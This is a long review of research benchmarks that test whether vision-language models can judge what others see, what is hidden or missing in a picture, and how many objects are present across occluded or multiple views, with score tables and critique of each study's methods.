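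The researchers tested 12 models in July and August 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models averaged 83% on the control questions and slightly above 54% on the perspective questions, where guessing would give 50%. GPT and Gemini models were close to perfect on the controls and the open models scored around 70%, but models with higher control scores did not tend to do better on perspective taking. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.10. A Spearman correlation is 1 when both tests rank the models in the same order and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

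The low correlation is weak evidence because, with only 12 models, a correlation of 0.10 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.6. Several models were also bunched near the top on the controls, and most were bunched near chance on the perspective questions, so small random differences in score could change their ranks. It is safer to conclude that a model could recognise almost everything in these images and still do little better than chance on questions about what someone in them could see.

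### Does the gap show a separate ability?

A perspective question needs more steps than a recognition question. The model must find the observer, find the object, read the observer's direction and combine the results. If each of these four steps succeeded 90% of the time, the model would complete all four only 66% of the time, even if it had no special weakness in perspective taking. A gap between recognition and perspective scores therefore does not by itself show that the abilities are distinct.

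On Isle-Brick-V2, GPT-4o identified the object's location correctly in 98.6% of the photographs and the figure's direction in 72.9%, so it got both right in at least 71.5%. If it answered the visibility question correctly in those cases and guessed correctly in half of the rest, it would score about 86%, close to its actual 87.5%. It could therefore have reached that score by combining the object's location with the figure's direction. However, it scored only 59.0% on where the object lies relative to the figure, well below the 71.5% for which it had answered both earlier questions correctly. The calculation is approximate, since a lucky answer to one question need not carry over to another, but it suggests that the extra difficulty lies in converting compass directions into the figure's front, back, left and right, which is the Level 2 part of the task.

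In the older datasets too, models did not simply fail more as scenes became more complex. In Isle-Bricks scenes with one figure, one object and no wardrobe, the average score was 51%. Adding a second object raised it to 62%, adding a wardrobe instead left it almost unchanged at 53%, and adding both a wardrobe and a second figure lowered it to 39%. These groups of images are small, so the exact differences are unreliable. Still, the number of things in the scene mattered less than having to decide whose view to take. Asking models to reason step by step before answering improved perspective scores by an average of 13%, which would be expected if chaining were part of the problem. The gain was uneven, and GPT-4o did not improve.

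A better control keeps the question and the objects the same and changes only the direction the observer faces. Prunty and colleagues did this with their figure seen from above. GPT-4o identified the symbol on the floor 91% of the time and was always right about which side of the picture it was on. When asked whether the symbol was on the figure's left or right, it scored 78% if the figure's direction was within 45 degrees of the viewer's and 19% if the two directions were nearly opposite. Random errors would have moved accuracy towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so a score of 19% means that the model was consistently answering on some other basis, most plausibly the picture's own left and right.

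Leonard and Murray found the same pattern in left-right questions from Isle-Brick-V2, where LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 100% when the figure shared the camera's view and 27% when it did not. The model could get the perfect score by reading left and right off the picture, so that score doesn't show that it could take the figure's perspective. The wording and the kind of object were the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of a different viewpoint on accuracy.

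A test can also remove the need to recognise objects. Prunty and colleagues adapted the Director Task, in which a person behind a grid of shelves asks for an object but cannot see into some of the compartments. One version showed the model a picture of the shelves. The other gave it a text grid that named every object and marked the blocked compartments. Models scored higher with text, so visual processing accounted for part of the difficulty, but the pattern across conditions was similar. Across both versions, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, chose correctly 97% of the time when no hidden object also fitted the description and 37% when one did. Failure to recognise the objects cannot explain the drop in the text version, because the grid named them.

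None of these designs fully matches the number of steps. A stricter control would require the same turn without an observer. For Isle-Brick-V2, the question could be, "If the top of the picture were east, in which direction would the dog be from the figure?" A model that could do this but failed when the turn came from the figure's viewpoint would have a problem specific to perspective taking. If a model did equally badly on both, a general weakness in rotating directions would be the simpler explanation. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* includes component tests of this kind, and 22 of its 24 models scored lower than their separate abilities would predict.

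A test that compares recognising objects with knowing who can see them has to ask about each separately. In *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) used a scene in which a partition hid the largest block from a director who asked for "the largest block". They tested six GPT models, from GPT-5.5 to the GPT-6 family, with and without first asking which blocks the director could see. Asking this first raised the share of replies choosing the hidden block by 12 to 88 percentage points, although the models mostly reported the director's view correctly. It seems to have led them to read the request as meaning the largest block in their own view, rather than the largest the director could see. When the prompt stated that the director neither knew about nor referred to hidden blocks, fewer than 1% of replies combined a correct report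 with the wrong choice. When a model answers correctly about visibility and then chooses wrongly, the test's wording can therefore be the cause, and only a matching prompt without the first question can rule that out.

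## Can models tell what is visible and what is hidden from the camera?

Questions about what is visible should be easiest when the observer is the camera, because the model does not have to imagine another viewpoint. The best models answer most simple questions of this kind correctly, but they do much worse than people when the answer depends on which object is in front or how much of an object is covered. They also make many errors when a picture lacks something normally found in that kind of scene. The size of the measured gap between models and people depends heavily on how researchers score the answers.

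### One change to the photograph, one change to the question

VB, the set of staged smartphone photographs by Tripathi, tests whether a model's answer changes when the evidence changes. Each of its 100 families crosses two photographs with two wordings of a question. With a negated question as the second wording, the laundry-basket family looks like this:

| | "Is the laundry basket visible?" | "Is the laundry basket not visible?" |
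|---|---|---|
| Basket outside the frame | false | true |
| Basket inside the frame | true | false |

Changing only the photograph or only the wording reverses the correct answer, and changing both restores it. The main score excludes the bottom-right combination, which Tripathi uses to check the photographs and the wording.

The flip rates count an abstention as a failure. A model that answers both questions in the top row correctly but abstains when the basket comes into the frame therefore passes on the change of wording but fails on the change of image.

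Only 20 of the 100 families concern an object blocking the view. Another 20 concern where someone is looking, 15 concern things outside the frame, and 13 concern darkness, glare or distance. Eleven ask about things no photograph could show, such as a device's PIN. The remaining three groups have seven families each and cover details that need magnification, questions with too little context, and what one person can tell about another person's view. Tripathi gives a separate score only for the last group, so the results describe judgements of visibility in general and don't isolate occlusion.

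The composite score gives 70% of its weight to the confidence-based score, which rewards a correct answer with its stated confidence and an abstention with 0.25. The average of the two flip rates counts for 15%. A further 10% depends on whether more confident answers are more often correct, and 5% on the questions about what one person can tell about another's view. Tripathi tested nine models between January and March 2026:

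| Model | Composite | Confidence-based score | Followed image change | Followed wording change | Wording minus image | Abstentions (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.728 | 0.769 | 0.800 | 0.893 | +0.093 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.659 | 0.871 | +0.212 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.678 | 0.747 | 0.743 | 0.892 | +0.149 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.793 | 0.845 | +0.052 | 78 |
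| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.570 | 0.580 | 0.570 | 0.671 | +0.101 | 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.505 | 0.543 | 0.424 | 0.644 | +0.220 | 25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.476 | 0.508 | 0.507 | 0.493 | −0.014 | 30 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.445 | 0.498 | 0.610 | 0.373 | −0.237 | 24 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.419 | 0.509 | 0.307 | 0.180 | −0.127 | 50 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the OpenAI and Google models here, scored level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and ahead of GPT-5. GPT-5 scored lower partly because it abstained on 78 of the 300 scored items. Every scored item has a true or false answer, so abstaining never earns full marks, unlike in the fully occluded scenes of Zhang and colleagues. When GPT-5 did answer, it was right 85.1% of the time, the highest rate of the nine models. But its abstentions don't explain the whole gap. GPT-5 gave about 189 correct answers and GPT-4o about 236. If GPT-5 had answered the other 78 items and got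 half of them right, it would have reached about 228.

A model that answered "true" every time with full confidence would score 0.667 and get 200 of the 300 items right. GPT-4o and the two Gemini models beat both figures, and no other model beat either. Some of the middling scores are therefore weak evidence about a model's ability to judge visibility.

### Why changes of wording were easier to follow

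Six of the nine models followed the change of wording more often than the change of image. Tripathi says this gap is largest for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the table shows larger gaps for Gemma 3 12B (0.220) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.212). InternVL3-8B has the largest gap in either direction (0.237), but it followed the change of image more often.

These rates cover only the families in which a model got the base item right, between 58 and 85 of the 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the wording in 74 of its 85 families and the image in 56, a gap of 18. GPT-5's gap is three families out of 58, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reversal is a single family, so neither is much evidence.

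Tripathi's explanation is that models handle logical negation better than small visual changes. That is plausible, since a model that has correctly judged the basket to be out of sight needs only logic to answer the negated question, while it has to notice the basket to answer correctly about the second photograph. But a general tendency to judge things "not visible" would produce the same pattern. A model that judged the object "not visible" in every photograph would answer the base item and the negated question correctly and fail whenever the object appeared, giving it a perfect wording rate and an image rate of zero. In the paper's examples, the physical change always makes something easier to see. Families in which the change hides an object would help to separate a bias towards "not visible" from a failure to notice changes.

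The wording seems to have been the obstacle for the two smallest models. Qwen3-VL-8B followed only 18% of the wording changes, which Tripathi attributes partly to trouble with negated questions. It also answered 49 scored items in a format the scoring program could not read, so its composite score partly measures how well it followed instructions.

A robot that has to decide whether to look again also needs its confidence to track whether it is right. Tripathi ranks each model's answers by stated confidence and measures how strongly higher confidence goes with being correct. A score of 0 means that confidence carries no information about correctness, and 1 is the maximum. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.394. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost as accurate when it answered (79.4% against 80.4%) but scored −0.106, so its more confident answers tended to be less accurate.

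On the questions about what one person knows about another's view, GPT-4o scored highest, with 20 of 21 correct, and InternVL3-8B scored lowest, with 9. Because there were so few questions, the plausible ranges are wide, at 77% to 99% for GPT-4o and 24% to 64% for InternVL3-8B.

### What would removing an object reveal?

A model can often answer VB's questions by checking whether one thing appears in the picture. Questions about how objects are arranged in depth are harder. *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?* (Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma, 2026) uses 3,034 questions to test whether models represent a scene in three dimensions or only as a list of objects.

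Imagine a counter on which a kettle partly covers a mug and a vase, while a lamp covers another part of the vase. Three of the six tasks concern this kind of arrangement:

- **Removing one object (602 questions).** If the kettle goes, which partly hidden objects become fully visible? Only the mug, because the lamp still covers part of the vase.
- **Revealing a target (330 questions).** What is the smallest set of objects to remove so that the vase is fully visible? The kettle and the lamp.
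- **Seeing through an object (900 questions).** If the kettle were transparent, what would be visible through it? The mug and the vase.

A fourth task (300 questions) asks which objects have a visible reflection. In the last two tasks, the model has to swap objects so that four of them stand in a given order from left to right, without collisions. If the picture shows a clock, a mug, a vase and a radio, and the requested order is clock, radio, vase, mug, the model should swap the mug and the radio. One swap is enough in 602 questions, and the other 300 may need several.

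The researchers generated the pictures with Nano Banana 2, Google's image generator, and human annotators wrote the correct answers and graded all 18,204 responses. These are the percentages correct:

| Model | Remove one | Reveal a target | See through | Reflections | One swap | Several swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 | 44.4 | 44.2 | 43.5 | 7.0 | 96.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0 | 24.2 | 24.1 | 4.0 | 92.5 | 77.3 |
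| Qwen3.5-VL-397B | 22.9 | 35.8 | 24.8 | 2.0 | 94.9 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 21.0 | 13.9 | 15.3 | 2.3 | 80.7 | 67.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 14.6 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 1.7 | 77.4 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.9 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 67.6 | 53.3 |

All six models could reason at length before answering. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that models lack an internal 3D model of the scene. On this account, models can plan when the layout is plainly visible but fail when they must infer depth order or trace a reflection to its source. As further support, the researchers point out that each model scores similarly on the three occlusion tasks despite their different wording. Their analysis of one open model's internals also suggests that spatial information becomes inaccessible before it reaches the language model.

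### A missing scene model or a strict test?

The occlusion and reflection tasks require complete lists, so an annotator marked an answer wrong whether it named two of three correct objects or none. If a model had a 75% chance of identifying each of three correct objects and never added a wrong one, it would give the full list only 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 42% of the time, close to what Gemini 3.1 scored. The paper doesn't report how many objects the correct answers contain or how many answers were nearly right, so the scores don't show whether a model misses one object or most of them.

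For the task of revealing a target, the grading rules in the appendix also require the model to list the objects in the right order, although the prompt doesn't include this requirement. If the graders applied this rule, a model could name exactly the right objects and still fail.

The three occlusion scores may therefore be similar because the tasks draw on the same missing ability, as the researchers argue, or because all three use strict list scoring, which could keep their scores low. The swap results count against strict scoring as the full explanation. A sequence of several swaps is also an answer with several parts, but three of the six models gave a correct one at least 77% of the time, so strict scoring alone does not push every score below 45%.

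But the swap tasks are also easier in another way. The prompt states that only the left-to-right order matters, so a model can solve most of the problem by reading four positions off the flat picture. A random choice among the six possible pairs of the four named objects would be right 17% of the time. Maheshwari and colleagues add that models rarely proposed a swap that would make objects collide (at most 6.7% of responses), which they take as evidence that models perceive the objects' volumes. This evidence would be stronger if the paper reported how many of the possible swaps would have caused a collision. If few would, a model that ignored volume would also seldom make this error. A model could therefore score high on the swap tasks using only a list of objects and their positions in the picture.

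In the reflection task, each scene has seven objects on a shiny surface. Annotators erased the reflections of two objects in Photoshop, so the correct answer is the other five. A model that reasons "the counter is polished, so everything on it has a reflection" lists all seven and scores zero. The researchers wanted to catch this shortcut, and in one example a model explained its answer this way. However, an accurate 3D model of the scene would also predict seven reflections, because a real polished counter would reflect every object. The task therefore tests whether a model checks the surface for each reflection, much more than whether it understands geometry. A model that knew exactly five reflections remained and guessed which ones would be right 1 time in 21 (4.8%), so most of the scores of 1% to 7% are no better than such a guess.

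The conclusions are also limited because the pictures come from an image generator, which keeps no record of what is behind an object. The annotators could rely only on what each picture shows, so the removal question asks about objects that are already partly visible. Low scores on it are evidence that models have trouble with the order of objects in depth, not that they can't infer that a completely hidden mug exists. Borderline cases also depend on how the annotators defined "visible" and "occluded", but the appendix meant to contain those definitions has only an outline.

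Maheshwari and colleagues also tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for robots, on only 200 questions, all of which Gemini 3.1 had answered wrongly. It got 18% of the removal questions right, 22% of those about revealing a target, 14% of those about seeing through an object and 2% of those about reflections. The researchers conclude that training for physical tasks doesn't close the gap. But Gemini 3.1 necessarily scores zero on this set, and a related model is likely to find the same questions hard. The robotics model can solve some questions that Gemini 3.1 got wrong, but its scores can't be compared with those in the table. The set also has no swap questions, so it can't show the contrast between tasks.

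The study has no human scores, so a score of 44% is hard to interpret. Its meaning depends on how often people would agree about which objects would become "fully visible".

### Occlusion questions with a human comparison

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Visible*, avoided the problem of incomplete lists by using multiple-choice questions, and they also tested people. Their benchmark, O-Bench, has 4,588 questions about 1,365 images. They took real photographs in which the target object was fully visible, generated a second object on a transparent background, and pasted it either over the target or beside it. Because they had the original photograph, they knew exactly what the pasted object hid. They used GPT-4o to suggest objects and choose the most natural-looking placements, and people then narrowed about 40,000 composites down to the final set.

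The five tasks run from noticing an occlusion to measuring it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average of the 22 models, all from 2025 or earlier. The human scores come from three volunteers, who answered 500 questions each. All scores are percentages:

| Task | Chance level | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one named object partly hide another? | 50 | 84.5 | 97.0 |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 50 | 76.7 | 96.7 |
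| Which description fits the complete object? | 25 | 66.3 | 91.3 |
| Questions that require picturing the complete object | 25 | 51.1 | 84.0 |
| What share of the object is hidden? | 25 | 32.5 | 79.0 |
| Average | 35 | 62.2 | 89.6 |

The first two rows are relevant to the dispute about strict scoring because yes-or-no questions don't require a complete list. The best model still scored 12 to 20 percentage points below people, so models of that period had a real weakness in perceiving occlusion. The weakness was much milder than scores of 6% to 45% suggest, although the images, questions and models differ too much for an exact comparison.

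Many models did no better than chance at deciding whether an object was partly hidden. Liu and colleagues traced this to a tendency to under-report occlusion. Most models recognised fewer than half of the partly hidden objects. The largest DeepSeek-VL2 model was only 38.5% accurate, as one would expect if the correct answer was usually "yes" and the model usually answered "no". When the open models misjudged how much of an object was hidden, they underestimated it an average of 61.1% of the time.

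Models also did worse when more of an object was hidden. On average, the 22 models chose the right description 57.3% of the time when less than a fifth of the object was hidden, and 36.8% of the time when two-fifths or more was hidden. Some decline is expected because a heavily covered object offers fewer clues. The paper doesn't give human scores at each level of occlusion, so it's unclear how much of the drop is specific to models.

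The hardest task was estimating what share of an object is hidden. The answer options are neighbouring bands 5 percentage points wide, such as 10–15% and 15–20%, so a model has to picture the complete outline and compare areas. The 22 models averaged 27.3%, barely above chance. People scored 79%, so the task is possible despite the narrow bands. Among the questions that require picturing the complete object, models averaged 34.1% on numerical questions, such as how many tyres a partly hidden truck has, compared with 39.1% on the others.

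Liu and colleagues could switch reasoning on and off in three models, and each scored about 5 percentage points higher on average when it reasoned before answering. InternVL3 improved from 46.0% to 51.2% between its 14-billion- and 38-billion-parameter versions, but the 78-billion-parameter version did no better, at 51.0%.

The occluder in every scene is a pasted object. It might have slightly unnatural edges or lighting, which could make it easier to spot than an object that was really there. The results could therefore overstate the models' ability on the simplest tasks.

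### The same questions with and without options

*SPATIALAB* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,400 questions, directly measures how much the answer format matters. Models answered the same questions twice, once by choosing from four options and once in their own words. The images are real photographs, either found on the web or taken by the team. On average, each contains about 21 objects, of which 12 are only partly visible.

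One of the six categories covers depth and occlusion and has 259 questions. The questions are about which object is in front, what a partly hidden object is, what must be under a blanket or behind a screen, what can be seen through glass or water, and what a mirror reflects. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the free-form answers. In a sample from this category, its grades matched the majority of three human graders 91% of the time.

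The third column below removes the benefit of guessing from the multiple-choice scores. It assumes anyone who doesn't know an answer picks one of the four options at random, so the share of known answers is (score − 25)/75. For GPT-5-mini, this is (54.8 − 25)/75 = 39.8%.

| | Four options (%) | Own words (%) | Four options, without guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54.8 | 34.7 | 39.8 |
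| o4-mini | 58.3 | 32.8 | 44.4 |
| InternVL3.5-72B | 57.1 | 20.5 | 42.9 |
| People | 74.1 | 50.2 | 65.5 |

People scored 24 percentage points lower without answer options, and only half of their free answers counted as correct. This was their weakest category in both formats. A low score on open questions about occlusion can therefore reflect hard or ambiguous questions as well as a weak model. This adds to the doubt about the removal and transparency results, which also come from open questions, but with stricter grading and no human comparison.

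The format affects some models more than others. Guessing accounts for most of GPT-5-mini's drop, but InternVL3.5-72B, which was among the best with options, lost more than half of its score even after the correction for guessing. Options can help a model by narrowing the question or by letting it pick the most plausible answer with little use of the picture. InternVL3.5-72B probably relied on such help more than GPT-5-mini did.

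Gemini 2.5 Pro and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash have the highest free-answer scores in the paper's table for this category, both 45.45%. These scores probably come from a smaller sample than the full set of 259 questions, because no whole number of correct answers out of 259 gives that percentage (117 would be 45.17% and 118 would be 45.56%). The highest score consistent with the full set is GPT-5-mini's 34.7%.

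When given answer options, GPT-5-mini and o4-mini surprisingly scored higher on completely hidden objects (both 69%) than on partly hidden ones (54% and 50%, respectively). A model can often work out what is under a blanket from the blanket's shape and from what people keep in such places, whereas judging which of several overlapping objects is in front requires close attention to edges. Only 39 questions cover complete occlusion, so the margin of error is about ±14 percentage points, but the result does not suggest that completely hidden objects are especially hard.

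GPT-5-mini also did far better on reflective surfaces here, answering 54% of the questions correctly when given answer options and 32% when answering in its own words, compared with the 1% to 7% that Maheshwari and colleagues report. The models differ, but a gap this large suggests that the erased reflections and the demand for a complete list caused much of the collapse.

Wasi and colleagues also examined wrong answers individually. Models often misjudged the depth order of objects when one was thin or partly covered. In crowded scenes they sometimes answered about the wrong object, and their free-form answers could include fluent explanations that the picture did not support. Errors were more frequent when a question required combining clues, such as depth order and relative size.

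### When an expected part is missing

The newest results, from October 2026, concern things a viewer would expect to see. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) edited 175 real photographs of ordinary objects to make 452 pictures, each missing one essential part, such as a bicycle's handlebar or a kettle's spout. They used an image generator for 64% of the edits and a manual eraser for the rest. The model sees one picture and says whether the part is clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. It also answers the same question about the original photograph, which shows whether it can recognise the part at all.

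All nine models answered at least 94% of the questions about the originals correctly. On the edited pictures, these were the rates of correct "not visible" answers for three of them and for people:

| | Part present (%) | Part removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1 | 70.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5 | 54.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8 | 46.9 |
| People | 100.0 | 97.6 |

The other six models scored between 39.6% and 60.4% on the edited pictures, and all nine models got the same 73 pictures wrong. The wrong answers were more often "clearly visible" than "hard to see", so the errors were not just cautious answers.

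Naming a handlebar in the question might lead a model to assume that there is one. To test this, Luo and colleagues asked five of the models to list every part they could see, using a prompt that did not mention the missing part. Corrected for parts that models leave out even when they are present, the detection rates were 40% to 67%, and the models ranked in the same order. The wording of the question therefore explains little of the failure.

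The human figure is probably somewhat too high. The three annotators behind it also decided which edits needed redoing, so the final set favours pictures on which they agreed. They rated the traces of editing at 2.8 on a five-point scale for the edited pictures and 1.4 for the originals, and these traces may have drawn their attention to the right place. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap of 27 percentage points between the annotators and the best model.

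These parts are absent rather than hidden, so the test doesn't measure occlusion directly, but it shows how models respond when a picture conflicts with expectation. In VB's base photographs, the object in question was usually something a scene could easily lack, such as a laundry basket, and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly rejected the claim in 85 of 100 cases. A bicycle is much less likely to lack a handlebar, and newer models often report one even when it is missing. Models may underreport occlusion in O-Bench for a similar reason, since a model that assumes an object is complete will neither notice a missing part nor report that something covers the object. This link is a conjecture, because no study has tested both errors in the same models.

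Telling a model that the part is missing corrects only some of its errors. Luo and colleagues showed each model its first answer together with a simulated object detector's report that the part had not been found. The average rate of correct answers rose from 50.6% to 66.1%, but 44% to 85% of initial errors remained, depending on the model. The researchers gave this report only for edited pictures, where it was true, so the experiment cannot show whether the models that changed their answers re-examined the picture or just accepted the report.

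## Can models count what is partly hidden or spread over several views?

Models often count correctly when one image shows every object. They make more mistakes when something hides part of the group, or when each of two images shows objects that the other doesn't. In a test from October 2026, the best model counted correctly in only half of the scenes where neither image showed every object.

### Three counts of one room

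Suppose a meeting room holds six chairs, A to F, in two rows of three. One camera shows A, B and C, and a second camera shows B, C, D and E. A cupboard hides F from both cameras.

| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| How many chairs can the first camera see? | 3 |
| How many different chairs appear in the two images? | 5 |
| How many chairs are in the room? | 6 |

Adding the two views gives 3 + 4 = 7, which counts B and C twice. Taking the larger view gives 4 and leaves out A. The correct total is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, and to reach it a model has to match the two chairs that appear in both images, a task called *cross-view correspondence*. This is harder for chairs than for people in different clothes, since only a chair's position may distinguish it from its neighbours. One method is to draw a map of the scene from above, which *Imaginative Perception Tokens Enhance Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal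 Language Models* uses as a training target. Each object has a single place on the map, so a chair that appears in two images is counted once.

Answering six requires *amodal counting*, which includes objects hidden by an occluder. A viewer can infer chair F only because the rows are regular and one place seems to be missing. If the chairs were placed at random, a viewer could not tell from the images whether there was a sixth. The question's wording also matters, because a model that answers "five" to the last question may have counted well but left out what it could not see.

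### Continuing a pattern behind a box

Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested amodal counting with regular patterns in *CAPTURE*, a paper from the 2025 ICCV conference on computer vision. They used 924 photographs of objects such as cups, cans and bread rolls in neat arrangements, and covered part of each pattern with a black box. They also generated 1,250 simple pictures of 5 to 15 dots or squares in rectangles, circles or triangles. They told models to assume the pattern continued behind the box. Every picture also had a version without the box, which shows how well a model counts when nothing is hidden.

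The researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth instead of marking it right or wrong. For one picture, the error is:

error = 100 × |true count − answer| ÷ (true count + answer)

One example had 16 cups in four rows of four. GPT-4o answered 21, after describing three rows of five and adding two more columns behind the box. The error score is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum, so this answer scored 5/37, or 13.5%, although 21 is 31% too high. Scores on this scale are therefore roughly half the percentage by which the count is off. A reply with no usable number scored 100%.

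These are the average errors, in per cent, so lower is better:

| | Photographs, no box | Photographs, box | Generated, no box | Generated, box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3 | 14.8 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 19.0 | 29.3 | 6.6 | 11.7 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 23.5 | 26.0 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 23.8 | 30.1 | 17.1 | 19.0 |
| Molmo-7B | 25.9 | 32.5 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| InternVL2-8B | 26.2 | 32.9 | 16.4 | 17.6 |
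| People | – | 3.8 | – | 0.9 |

The human scores come from three students, who worked on 100 pictures of each kind. Every model did worse with the box, but most of the error on photographs occurred without it. On average, the box raised the models' error from 22.0% to 27.6%. CAPTURE therefore tests ordinary counting as much as reasoning about hidden objects.

The generated pictures contain 10 objects on average, and the box hides 2.73 of them. A model that counted every visible object and none of the hidden ones would answer about 7.27, for an error of 2.73/17.27 = 15.8%. This figure is approximate because it uses averages, but four of the six models had larger errors. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL had smaller errors, so they must have inferred at least some of the hidden objects.

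Pothiraj and colleagues made a similar comparison using CountGD, a specialised program that counts only visible objects. On the 149 photographs not used in its training, its error rose from 3.2% without the box to 10.3% with it, but was still lower than the VLMs' error. When the researchers put CountGD's count into the VLMs' prompts, the VLMs improved but remained worse than CountGD alone. So, on balance, the VLMs' guesses about the hidden objects made the total less accurate.

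### What changed when models knew where the objects were

To find out which step was failing, the researchers gave three models the objects' positions as coordinates in the prompt. One version listed only the visible objects, so the model still had to work out what the box hid. Another listed every object, including the hidden ones, so the model only had to count the entries. In a third test, an image generator replaced the box with a prediction of what lay behind it.

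| Error on photographs with the box (%) | No help | Visible objects listed | All objects listed | Box painted over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.3 | 17.7 | 9.6 | 22.6 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.9 | 25.1 | 17.5 | 31.1 |

The average error fell from 25.7% to 17.3% when the models were given the positions of the visible objects as text, and to 10.0% when they were also given the positions of the hidden ones. Finding the visible objects and inferring the hidden ones therefore caused similar amounts of error. The remaining 10.0% came from miscounting the listed positions, which isn't a vision problem. This split is approximate, because listing the visible positions also makes the pattern easier to work out.

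Using an image generator to paint over the box helped Qwen2-VL most and made GPT-4o slightly worse. The generator sometimes continued the pattern incorrectly, so a model could count the resulting picture correctly and still give the wrong answer.

Failure to recognise the type of pattern explains little of GPT-4o's or Qwen2-VL's error. With the box in place, GPT-4o correctly chose between rectangle, triangle and circle in 79% of the generated pictures, and Qwen2-VL did so in 86%. But recognising a rectangle is not enough to work out how many rows the box covers. Errors grew with the number of hidden dots and depended less on the total number.

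Regular patterns make it possible to infer the hidden count, but they limit what the results show about ordinary rooms. *Beyond Visible Evidence* (Arib, Akter and colleagues, 2025) points out that inference from a pattern may be less reliable where objects stand irregularly. The team added occluders to two existing counting datasets in which people had marked every object, so the true count is known even without a pattern. Their program, CountOCC, estimates the image features that the occluder covers and then counts. Its average miscount was 29% lower than CountGD's on CAPTURE's photographs and 20% lower on the test set of one of the new datasets. CountOCC is a specialised counter rather than a VLM, but its gains show that the visible surroundings contain usable information about what is hidden.

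The six VLMs in CAPTURE date from 2024 and early 2025, and five are small open models. The survey *Object Counting Across Modalities* (2026) reports that strong VLMs now often match or beat specialised counters when prompted to locate each object before counting. CAPTURE's error rates are therefore better evidence of why VLMs miscount than of how large their errors are today.

### Matching people and objects across cameras

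All-Angles Bench includes questions that require counting across several images. In *Seeing from Another Perspective*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2026) built it from 90 real scenes, such as basketball games and kitchens, each filmed from at least three positions. Its 2,132 questions fall into six categories, and about 250 of them are counting questions. A typical counting question shows all the available views and asks how many people are in the scene, with three answer options.

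People answered 86.3% of a sample of the counting questions correctly, and guessing would give 33%. Of the 38 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest on the full set of counting questions, at 66.5%. The newer Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58.2%, GPT-4o 55.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet 38.2%. Small differences between models mean little here, because GPT-4o scored only 43.0% in the first version of the study, by Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), which had the same number of questions. A different release of the model or a change in the prompts could explain the rise.

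Yeh and colleagues also compared scenes in which one view showed everybody with scenes in which no single view did. GPT-4o scored 65.5% when one view was enough and 41.8% when it had to combine views. In one scene that required combining views, it counted three people in one view and two in the other, and answered three. The gap was smaller for InternVL2.5-38B (73.2% and 65.5%) and Ovis2-34B (65.5% and 60.0%). Judging by the percentages, each group had about 55 questions, so only GPT-4o's gap is clearly larger than chance variation.

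Models counted more accurately when given help matching people across views, which suggests that matching was part of the difficulty. One prompt told the model to describe each person, match the descriptions across views and then count each person once. On scenes that needed several views, it raised GPT-4o's score from 41.8% to 61.8%, but the other two models gained less than 4 percentage points. Another method put matching visual marks on the same object in different views, which does most of the matching for the model. With the marks, GPT-4o reached 67.3% and the other two 74.5%. All three also improved by 5 to 15 points on scenes where one view was enough, so the marks probably made people easier to find as well as to match.

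Human reviewers then classified wrong answers from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash in all six categories. Most were failures to match objects across views or to work out how the views fitted together. Errors within a single image and language errors were less common. Labelling each answer by its earliest and dominant mistake takes some judgement, but the gains from the matching marks suggest the same weakness.

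### When the larger count is not enough

A correct total doesn't prove that a model matched anything. If both images show the same four chairs, a model can count either image and answer four. The same shortcut works if one image shows four chairs and the other shows two of those four. Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026), in *OneScene-Bench*, separated these cases from *complementary* pairs, in which each image shows at least one object that the other lacks, like the two views of the meeting room. They used 700 pairs of real photographs, and models had to give a number without any options. These are the percentages correct for seven of the 12 models:

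| | Both views show the same objects | One view shows them all | Complementary views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.5 | 76.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.0 | 63.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.0 | 70.7 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o | 61.5 | 52.3 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5 | 43.3 | 18.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 72.0 | 57.3 | 14.5 |

Gemini 3.7 Flash dates from August 2026 and GPT-5.5 from April, so the weakness persisted in models much newer than those in All-Angles Bench. The researchers did not test the GPT-6 family.

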